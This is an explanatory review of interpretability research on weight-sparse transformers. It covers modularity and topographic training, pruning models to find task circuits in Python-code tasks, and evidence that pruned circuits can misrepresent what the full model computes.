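| Leaving out information about token positions | Roughly neutral for the loss |
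| A learned "attention sink", which lets a head attend to nothing | Cleaner attention circuits, little change in loss |
| Training on more tokens | Lowers the loss but generally enlarges the circuits |

The dense table holds only statistics on which tokens commonly follow which, so it is easy to interpret, and the sparse weights don't have to store this information. The team also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training. They kept it because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. Many of these comparisons used models only 256 to 1,024 channels wide, and settings changed between experiments, so the appendix is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

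Gao and colleagues also compared their hard limit with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. This count gives no gradient for training, so they used a method by Louizos and colleagues (2018) that gives each weight a random gate and penalises the expected number of open gates. At high penalties the model often closed every gate and stopped learning, much as the crispness penalty turned operands into constants. The researchers had to stop the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum. Even with this change, the loss was slightly higher than with the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

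### Why few connections should keep concepts apart

In a dense model, spreading a concept over five residual channels takes no extra weights, because every neuron already has a weight for every channel. With a limit on connections, spreading uses up weights that the model could use elsewhere. If one neuron writes a concept to the stream and ten others read it, the concept takes 11 weights when it has its own channel, but 55 when it is spread over five channels, because each of the 11 neurons then needs five weights. Rotating the residual stream would likewise require more connections, because it would turn most of the model's zeros into nonzero weights.

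The limit on connections also reduces the benefit of using one neuron for both cats and cars. If the two concepts affect the output differently, a shared neuron needs two incoming and two outgoing weights. Two separate neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, also need four weights in total, not counting biases, and they don't confuse cats with cars. But if both concepts have the same effect, the shared neuron needs only one outgoing weight, for a total of three. A limit on connections should therefore separate concepts that the model uses differently, and may merge those it uses in the same way.

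Two concepts can still share a residual channel, because reading and writing them takes the same number of weights whether they use one channel or two. Sharing adds interference, so it helps only when the model has too few channels.

Gao and colleagues found that even in their sparse models, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in harder tasks. This happens much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may work better than none. Another possibility is that their models are too narrow, with thousands of channels where a typical sparse autoencoder has millions of features.

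### Why a wider model can do more with the same number of weights

Doubling both dimensions of the example matrix makes it connect 2,000 channels to 8,000 neurons, with 16 million positions. If it still has 4,000 nonzero weights, only 1 position in 4,000 is filled, and each neuron has half a weight on average. The wider matrix can reproduce any arrangement from the smaller one by leaving the extra neurons unconnected. It can also represent arrangements that the smaller one can't, such as separate neurons for concepts that previously had to share.

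The gain in flexibility comes from the choice of which weights are nonzero. Recording the positions of 4,000 nonzero weights takes about 46,000 bits when there are 4 million possible positions and about 54,000 bits when there are 16 million. Having four times as many possible positions adds two bits per nonzero weight. In general, the number of bits grows roughly as L0 · log *N*, where *N* is the total number of weights.

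Gao and colleagues found that widening a model at a fixed L0 lowered its pretraining loss and made its circuits smaller. Reducing L0 at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Sparser weights made the residual stream's activations sparser, even without a direct limit on them. Limiting activations somewhat helped further, but a very strict limit worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

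Other researchers have since used the method at different levels of sparsity. The main comparisons in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) use models in which 75% of the weights are zero. At that level, the 1,000-by-4,000 matrix keeps a million weights, or 250 per neuron, which leaves much more room to spread a concept. Results from such a model may not apply to one with a single weight per neuron.

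*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a variant by Drori (2026) that joins a sparse core to a dense output layer and loses less capability than a fully sparse model. The paper also tries to explain individual weights without first choosing a behaviour. A language model reads text where a weight matters and proposes descriptions of the weight, and the highest-scoring description becomes its interpretation. This is practical in a sparse model because the weights need no further decomposition.

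### Charging connections by their length

Gao and colleagues limit how many connections a model has but let training determine which ones. Modularity training instead encourages groups of neurons to connect mainly among themselves, in the hope that researchers can study each group separately.

Sparsity alone can make a network look modular. In one experiment of *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), removing the smallest weights from networks trained on random data made them easier to divide into groups of neurons, but no easier to divide than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), trained small networks to be easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy.

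Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position. A long connection in a brain takes up space and energy, but in an ordinary network the order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference. Liu and colleagues add a cost for length to the loss:

λ Σ *d* |*w*|, with *d* = *A* |*x* − *x′*| + *y*

The positions *x* and *x′* of the two connected neurons run from 0 to 1 across their layers, and *y* is the distance between layers. With *A* = 2 and *y* = 0.1, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.1 for a connection straight up to the next layer and 2.1, or 21 times as much, for one across the full width. Setting *A* to zero gives an ordinary L1 penalty on weights. Gradient descent can get stuck with important neurons far from the neurons they connect to, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer every 200 steps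 when this shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its weights when swapped, so the network still computes the same function.

The method worked well on small problems with a known structure. In two examples, the network developed parts that matched this structure, although the training did not specify them. One network, trained to predict two outputs that depended on separate pairs of inputs, split into two parallel parts, one for each pair. The other, trained to compute the distance between two points, had a layer whose only active neuron closely tracked the squared distance, the quantity needed just before the final square root.

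However, a visible module may not correspond to a separate concept. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, and it formed three modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers interpret the modules as three votes on the same answer, so locating a module doesn't make it possible to remove part of the task cleanly. In a small transformer, several neurons carried information about a quantity the model had to infer, but none determined it alone.

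The networks in their diagrams also look sparser than they are, because the diagrams include every weight and the small ones are too thin to see. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on two of the three formula tasks rose about 8-fold and 11-fold from very low levels. The layout varied with the random seed, so researchers would have to find the modules again in each new model. All the experiments ran on a laptop-class processor in at most two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scale. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning and adds ways to detect the modules, which Liu and colleagues had identified by eye.

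### Dividing a layer into clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, drop the distances and divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters in advance. They measure

*C* = (sum of *w*² within clusters) / (sum of *w*² over all weights)

and train the network to increase *C* as well as to predict well. With four equal clusters, random weights give *C* = 0.25, and *C* = 1 means that no weights cross between clusters. Ordinary training produces little of this structure. Even when the researchers used an algorithm to look for the best two clusters in an image model, *C* was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights.

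This is a much weaker restriction than allowing only one nonzero weight in a thousand. Four separate clusters in the 1,000-by-4,000 matrix leave a million weights, and each neuron can still read from 250 channels. Within a cluster, the residual stream can rotate freely, and nothing encourages each neuron to represent a single concept. Squaring the weights also reduces the penalty on small connections between clusters. A hundred weights of 0.1 count the same as one weight of 1, but together they carry ten times as much signal if their inputs are equal.

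Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters had at least divided up the tasks. They ran the model with only one cluster switched on, to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a task, and with only that cluster switched off, to see whether it was necessary. In an image model, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But the clusters of an ordinary model, which are arbitrary groups of neurons, also specialised in image classes.

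The language models showed even less specialisation. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia, another small language model, on Wikipedia text. A single cluster could rarely predict correctly on its own, with or without the modularity loss. Gemma, a Google model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, showed hardly any specialisation with or without the loss, and performed worse with it. They did find smaller circuits in the modular image model, which is plausible because the loss removes connections between clusters. Dividing the network therefore made circuits easier to find without assigning concepts to separate clusters.

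These results are less encouraging than those of earlier work on the idea. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) used a similar "enmeshment loss". Golechha withdrew a later version of that paper in July 2025.

### Making neighbouring neurons alike

TopoLoss also gives neurons positions, but it penalises differences between neighbours rather than the number or length of connections. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) developed it in *TopoNets* to imitate the brain, where nearby cells tend to have similar functions. They arrange a layer's neurons on a two-dimensional sheet, with each neuron's incoming weights at its position. They then blur the sheet and reward the network when the original is similar to the blurred copy. They measure similarity with the cosine, which depends only on the pattern of the weights, so shrinking all the weights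 doesn't improve it.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model easier to interpret. They present their loss as the one from *TopoNets*, but it has a different formula:

α Σ ‖*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*‖², summed over neighbouring neurons *i* and *j*

Halving all the weights cuts this penalty to a quarter but would leave the cosine version unchanged. The penalty can also favour mixed neurons. If one neuron responds only to feature 1, with weights (1, 0), and its neighbour responds only to feature 2, with weights (0, 1), the penalty is 2α. If both have weights (0.5, 0.5), each mixes the two features, but the penalty is zero. There is little reason to expect such a penalty to make neurons monosemantic.

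Ranka and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. They used three random seeds at each of three penalty strengths. For each of 20 classes, they picked the 16 neurons that the class activated most. They copied those neurons' activations from an image of that class into the model as it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the output scores changed. They calculated the patching ratio by dividing this change by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

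| Penalty strength α | Patching ratio | Mean distance between the 16 neurons | Neuron selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

Selectivity is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them. Selectivity barely changed, while the 16 chosen neurons gained influence relative to random ones. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates circuits in spatial clusters without making single neurons more selective.

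The evidence for spatial clusters is weak. The researchers chose the 16 neurons by their activations, regardless of their position on the sheet. In the baseline model, these neurons were about as far apart as random neurons (10.60 compared with 10.62), and at the strongest penalty they were only 6.1% closer together than in the baseline. At α = 0.1 they were just 0.7% closer, which could easily be chance, yet the patching ratio had already made more than half of its total gain, so the gain at that strength probably didn't come from the neurons being closer together.

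The rise in the ratio is also less certain than the reported p < 0.0001 suggests. Ranka and colleagues calculated that value by treating 60 combinations of class and seed as separate observations, although they trained only three models at each strength. When they compared averages for each seed, they got p = 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a smaller four-layer model, with one seed per setting, the ratio never rose above 1.42.

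Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the models and found 11% fewer active features per token at the strongest penalty, which could mean less superposition. But the models' accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in that number, so the drop may partly reflect a worse model. The count is also puzzling because they describe an autoencoder that allows 32 active features per token, yet report more than 1,100.

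## Finding the circuit for a task in a weight-sparse model

Gao and colleagues compared weight-sparse models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, too many for anyone to read one by one. They therefore picked simple behaviours and looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could carry out each one. They used the circuit's size to measure how interpretable the model is, since a smaller circuit leaves less to read.

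### The tasks and the size of a circuit

They wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the model reads some Python code and has to choose between two continuations. Six of the tasks are:

| What the model has to track | The two continuations |
|---|---|
| Whether a string opened with a single or a double quote | `')` or `")` |
| How deeply a list is nested | `]` or `]]` |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
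| Whether a loop is a `for` loop or a `while` loop | `in` or `:` |
| Whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list | `:` or `,` |
| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |

The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. In the string task, for example, paired prompts differ only in the opening quote.

The size of a circuit is the number of edges between its nodes. A residual channel counts as one node where a layer reads from it and as another where a layer writes to it. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. The researchers average circuit sizes across tasks using the geometric mean, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, whereas their ordinary average is 505.

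### Switching nodes off

The pruning method gives every node *i* a switch *gᵢ* that is either 1 or 0. A node with its switch on keeps its activation *aᵢ*. A node with its switch off stays at *āᵢ*, its average over the pretraining data:

*aᵢ* → *gᵢaᵢ* + (1 − *gᵢ*)*āᵢ*

Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token, so the circuits describe how the model handles the whole task rather than a single prompt. Gao and colleagues call these circuits global.

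Nobody could try every combination of switches, because even 100 nodes allow about 10³⁰ of them. Instead, the researchers train the switches by gradient descent. Each switch depends on a number *τᵢ* between −1 and 1, and it is on when *τᵢ* is above zero. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + *c* · *k*

where *k* is the number of nodes left on and *c* is the price of keeping a node. The search for a good price starts at *c* = 0.0001. At that price, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

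Gradient descent can't train an on/off switch directly. Moving *τ* from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the switch on, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The researchers therefore use a version of the straight-through estimator. Each switch is strictly on or off when the model makes its predictions, but they compute the gradient using the slope of a smooth sigmoid curve.

Suppose the gradient indicates that turning a node on would lower the task loss by 0.01. Subtracting the penalty of 0.0001 leaves a net benefit of 0.0099, so training raises *τ*. If the node would lower the loss by only 0.00005, the penalty is larger than the reduction in loss, and *τ* falls until the switch goes off. At the method's starting settings, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 when *τ* is 0 and still about 0.20 when *τ* is −1, so a node that is off keeps receiving a training signal and can turn back on.

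The result depends heavily on settings such as the penalty for keeping nodes and the learning rate. An automatic tuner tries 256 combinations of settings for each model and task, or 5,120 pruning runs for one model on all 20 tasks. The early runs generally give poor circuits, and later runs give much smaller ones. At every level of accuracy, the learned switches find smaller circuits than a simpler method that keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the task loss. But they often leave in a few nodes that hardly matter, so an even smaller circuit may exist.

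After training the switches, the researchers look for the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Guessing evenly between the two possible continuations would give a loss of 0.69. The pruned models are often overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers also rescale and shift the final outputs. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

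Many circuit studies use activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair instead of with an average. Patching can miss parts of a circuit. In one of the tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, which varies from pair to pair. Patching leaves the name in place, so the nodes that copy it look irrelevant even though the model needs them. Freezing those nodes at their average over the pretraining data removes the name and reveals that they matter. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

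### Circuits about 16 times smaller

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The ratio was similar whatever target loss they chose. They could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

Part of the 16-fold gap in edges comes from how edges are counted. Pruning removes nodes, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, however little it matters. Suppose 20 channels and 20 neurons remain. In a dense model, each neuron reads from all 20 channels, which makes 400 edges. A sparse model with the same number of nodes has only 40 edges if each neuron reads from two channels. The gap is a fair measure of how many connections a researcher would have to read, but it doesn't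 mean the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons for each task.

Even if a circuit can do a task by itself, the full model may not depend on it, because the model may have a backup, like the second string-detecting neuron in the earlier example. To check for backups, the researchers reversed the test by freezing only the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, and leaving the rest working. Performance on the tasks dropped severely, so the rest of the model contains no full backup. Gao and colleagues still consider mean ablation an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

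A small circuit could also be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes and checked their description of each remaining node by changing its activation. They chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple. The circuits are far from typical, since the average circuit in the models of different sizes they compared had hundreds or thousands of edges. Readers can browse the other pruned circuits by model and task in OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*.

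### Closing a string

After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")` rather than `')`. The opening parenthesis and quote form a single token, so the correct prediction depends on which of two tokens, `("` or `('`, came earlier. A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges does this task almost perfectly.

In the circuit described in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the embedding, which turns each token into its first residual stream vector, marks double quotes on one channel and single quotes on another. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels, one for each kind of quote. Both neurons then write to the same two new channels. The first, a quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The second, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

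In a simplified version, let *d* be 1 at a double quote and *s* be 1 at a single quote. The detector is then *d* + *s* and the classifier is *d* − *s*:

| Token | *d* | *s* | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's output is at the opening quote, but the model predicts the closing quote at the end of the string. An attention head in layer 10 copies the output there, using the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends most strongly to tokens with a high key, which are the quotes. The sign of the copied output determines which closing quote the model predicts.

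The circuit needs both channels because the attention head averages over all the tokens it attends to. If the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0, the quote receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention, and the head outputs 0.95 for a double quote and −0.95 for a single one. Without the detector, all 21 tokens would receive equal attention, and the output would be about 0.05 or −0.05.

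The nine edges account for every step. Two run from the embedding's channels to the neurons, four from the neurons to the detector and classifier channels, and three through the attention head, for its key, value and output.

The constant query looked suspicious because queries normally depend on the token, so Gao and colleagues tested fixing it at a constant across all the pretraining data. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore captures most of the query's effect on the pretraining data as well as on the task prompts.

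They also looked at what the nodes respond to outside the task. In ordinary code, the channel that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as an especially clean example, and only some of the circuit's other nodes are as monosemantic.

### Counting brackets

The bracket task is to predict whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. Its circuit comes from a larger model, which has 0.4 billion parameters, including those that are zero, according to OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

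The circuit starts with the embedding of the `[` token, which writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these together into a single value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. This head's query is almost zero and its keys are the same for every token, so it attends to all tokens equally. Its output is therefore an average:

nesting signal ∝ number of opening brackets / number of tokens so far

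The head writes this signal to residual channel 1249, where a larger value means deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues note that the channel has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

The model must then turn this strength into a choice between two answers. A head in layer 4 does this with an attention sink, which lets it attend to none of the real tokens. The nesting signal sets the head's query, so a stronger signal raises the real tokens' score while the sink's score stays fixed at a high value. Suppose the real tokens are treated as a single token whose score is 120 times the signal, and the sink's score is 9. A flat list with a signal of 0.05 gives a score of 6, so the real tokens receive 5% of the head's attention. A nested list with a signal of 0.10 gives a score of 12, and they receive 95%. The head's output therefore switches almost fully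 on for the nested list, which makes the model predict `]]`.

Gao and colleagues had to simplify this circuit by hand to draw it with only seven nodes and four edges. The attention heads in layer 3 also add to channel 1249, and the last MLP layer amplifies the final signal. The researchers removed both and strengthened the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if the removed parts were doing something else.

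To test this, the researchers replaced each removed contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal. For layer 3's contribution to channel 1249, this raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. For the last MLP layer, replacement raised the loss by 0.000058 and deletion by 0.000269. Simple amplification explains roughly four-fifths of what each part contributes, and the drawn circuit leaves out the rest.

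### Two failures the circuit predicted

If the model really averages over brackets, it should make particular mistakes. The numbers below continue the example, in which the model predicts `]]` when the signal is above 0.075:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` (right) |
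| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 26 | 0.077 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. They put a comment containing an unmatched bracket above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. Python ignores comments, so the bracket in the comment should not have been counted.

They then gave the model nested lists of increasing length, up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 fell in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, and the model eventually closed the lists with only one bracket. The model's accuracy closely followed the channel's activation, so it is unlikely that the model was bad at long inputs for an unrelated reason.

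These tests are stronger evidence than a low task loss. The researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it, and the unpruned model made the long-list mistake. A description that only fit the original prompts would probably not have led them to such a specific weakness.

Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long lists. By studying the circuit, Gao and colleagues had therefore found a weakness in ordinary models that they might have missed by looking at those models directly. They report this transfer to dense models only for long lists, not for brackets in comments. The dense models may also count brackets by averaging, but they could fail for another reason, such as having seen few long nested lists in training. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens have a correlation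 of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random seeds. However, similar losses don't show that the models make their predictions in the same way.

### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the code begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Some lines later, `current` appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

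The model can't read the type from the first `current`, because that token comes before the value and attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. The `set()` token holds the type, but initially nothing there indicates which variable the value belongs to.

The researchers believe the model solves this in two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the `set()` or `""` token, which then holds both the name and the type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query to find the token holding the same name, and copies the type from it.

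The researchers understand this circuit less well than the other two. It uses four query-key channels and three value channels, and they can't assign a clear meaning to each one. They are "confident" about their account of the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, but only "believe" their account of this one. The variable in this task is always called `current`, so the experiment can't show whether the same channels would track a variable with a different name.

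### Finding a concept without a task

The three circuits each have a fixed location in their model, but to find them, the researchers first had to think of a behaviour and write prompts for it. This method wouldn't work for a behaviour nobody had thought of. Ideally, they could start from a node with a clear meaning and follow its connections until they had the whole circuit. To judge how practical this would be, they counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the rest of the model, including those the task doesn't use.

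| Circuit | Components | Edges | Could researchers trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |
| Parts left out of the bracket circuit | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 more | Probably not |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

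A person could read all 41 edges around the string circuit and work out which nine belong together. The bracket circuit would be much harder, with 1,500 edges once the omitted parts are included. The number of paths grows quickly with each step, because every edge leads to another node with its own edges. The string circuit's components have about 10 edges each, so following three steps from one of them would give around 1,000 paths. With the bracket circuit's 47 edges per channel, three steps would give more than 100,000.

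The number of edges only partly explains why a circuit is hard to trace. The variable circuit has about 14 edges per channel, not many more than the string circuit, yet Gao and colleagues think it may be difficult to trace. Its unclear channels are probably part of the reason, since a researcher who can't tell what a channel represents has little basis for choosing which edge to follow next.

Quote type is thus the most likely of the three concepts to be addressable without task data, but the researchers have only predicted this. They found the string circuit using task data, as they did for the others. The output channel for quote type also keeps the same meaning across ordinary code. Nesting depth has a fixed address too, channel 1249, but its value is ambiguous. In the example above, a signal of 0.05 means a flat list after 20 tokens and a nested list after 40, so interpreting it also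 requires knowing how much text came before.

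## Whether extracted circuits show what the model computes

The pruning method of Gao and colleagues searches for the smallest set of nodes that gets a task right. The search does not require these nodes to work as they do in the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on new models and found that pruning can return small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model.

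### A replication on short stories

Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories in English. His three sparse models had 1,024 to 4,096 residual channels, with between one weight in 64 and one in 500 nonzero. A dense model with 128 channels served as the comparison. He pruned them on three tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model has to track |
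|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | The gender of the name |
| Indirect object | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | The gender of the first name |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

On the pronoun and indirect-object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so his result doesn't depend on sparse models having fewer weights between the same nodes. The comparison is still rough because his models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights.

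The circuits also looked sensible. In the indirect-object circuit, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. One of its value channels responds to male names and another to female names. A female first name therefore makes the head's output positive, which lowers the score of "him".

### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the answers made no sense. The correct word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the nonsense word a probability of about 95%. On the real pronoun task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

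Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took three times as many nodes. But a researcher who found a 30-node circuit would normally consider it a good explanation. The search succeeds partly because there are about 10⁷² ways to pick 30 nodes out of 3,000. The model also already represents the gender of names somewhere, so pruning probably only has to connect that signal to two odd words.

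Drori also cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One commenter on his post objects that finding a usable screw in a big enough heap of scrap metal doesn't make it pointless to ask what a screw is for. That is a fair defence of studying circuits, but it doesn't help a researcher tell whether pruning found a circuit that the model uses or assembled one from unrelated parts.

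### Missing steps and changed roles

Even for real tasks, the pruned circuit can skip a step that the model performs. The pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, this head has no query or key nodes, so it attends equally to every token.

The pruned head still works because its remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose a prompt has seven tokens, where the name has a value of 1 if it is female and −1 if it is male, and every other token has a value of 0. The average is then 0.14 or −0.14, and its sign gives the right pronoun. Drori points out that the full model couldn't have used this shortcut, presumably because its other value channels would mix in signals from the rest of the sentence. The full model has to find the name first, and the circuit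 doesn't include that step.

Switching off nodes can also change what later nodes represent, because a node's activation depends on the nodes before it. For example, suppose a node adds two inputs. After a female name the inputs are 1 and −1, and after a male name they are −1 and 1. In the full model they cancel, so the node is always 0. If pruning removes one input, the node perfectly distinguishes female names from male ones.

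Drori found three nodes whose behaviour changed. The mildest case is a node in the indirect-object circuit that is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. Either version distinguishes the two genders. The other two cases are more serious:

- A node in the output of the second layer's attention appears to detect the gender of the first name and lower the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name at all.
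- A node in the output of the second layer's MLP appears to recognise questions. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

A researcher who read either circuit would learn about a mechanism that exists only after pruning.

### The same task with two rules

The indirect-object task gave Drori a way to test circuits on new inputs. He pruned only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules work on such prompts. The good rule is to use the pronoun that matches the first name, and the bad rule is to use the opposite of the second name's gender. They disagree when both names have the same gender:

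| First name | Second name | Right answer | Good rule | Bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

(Alex is a male name in this data.) The full model, with 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly follow the good rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits were almost never right on same-gender prompts, because they contained only the bad rule.

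The drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with the bad rule having some influence in the full model. Pruning may therefore have isolated a real but minor mechanism that looks like the whole explanation, which would mislead a researcher just as much. The runs also differed only in their random seed, so a single extraction can't show which rule the model follows.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports a related problem in models trained to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The researchers repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78–0.80, where 1 means the lists are identical. But at 75% weight sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. The extractions' rankings of the groups did agree more than chance would explain.

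The same researchers compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model with those in a sparse one and found an overlap of 0.03 when they broke ties at random. They had first measured an overlap of 0.67, which looked like a shared circuit, but many heads had equal scores and the software had broken ties by head number.

### How normalisation magnifies what is left

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation. Before a transformer makes its prediction, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, so the stream shrinks, and dividing by the smaller size makes whatever remains larger.

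Take a stream with four channels, in which a higher value on channel 1 favours "she" over "he". In the full model, ten nodes each add 0.4 to channel 1, for a total of 4, and unrelated nodes bring each of the other channels to 4 as well. The divisor is the root mean square, and the gap between the scores of "she" and "he" is three times the normalised value of channel 1. Now prune away everything except one of the ten nodes:

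| Version | Stream | Divisor | Channel 1 after dividing | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| One node, new divisor | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 2 | 99.8% |
| One node, original divisor | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 57% |

The remaining node supplies a tenth of the evidence, but the pruned model is more confident than the full one. With the original divisor, the circuit would need seven of the ten nodes to bring the task loss below 0.15. The magnification from the smaller divisor would also strengthen the weak 0.14 signal from the head that attends equally to every token.

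To close this loophole, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model on each batch of text and used them in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger at any given loss. When he repeated the test on same-gender prompts, freezing the divisors made the circuits generalise better in the model with 3,072 channels but, to his surprise, worse in the model with 1,024.

One possible reason is that Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could have affected every run for the smaller model. He still thinks freezing is right, but it evidently doesn't make the circuits faithful by itself.

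### Whether sparse training is to blame

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm. His results don't show that weight-sparse training is a poor idea, because a model could have clean circuits that the pruning misses.

They also don't show directly that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, because he set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. He chose zero because it gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly all his comparisons. He now thinks the average might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. A reply to his post reports that in other experiments, using the average generally gave smaller circuits than using zero. Using the average should shrink the residual stream less, but it doesn't remove the normalisation loophole. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not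 Simpler*, used averages in vision transformers and still had to stop the normalisation divisor from falling below the full model's.

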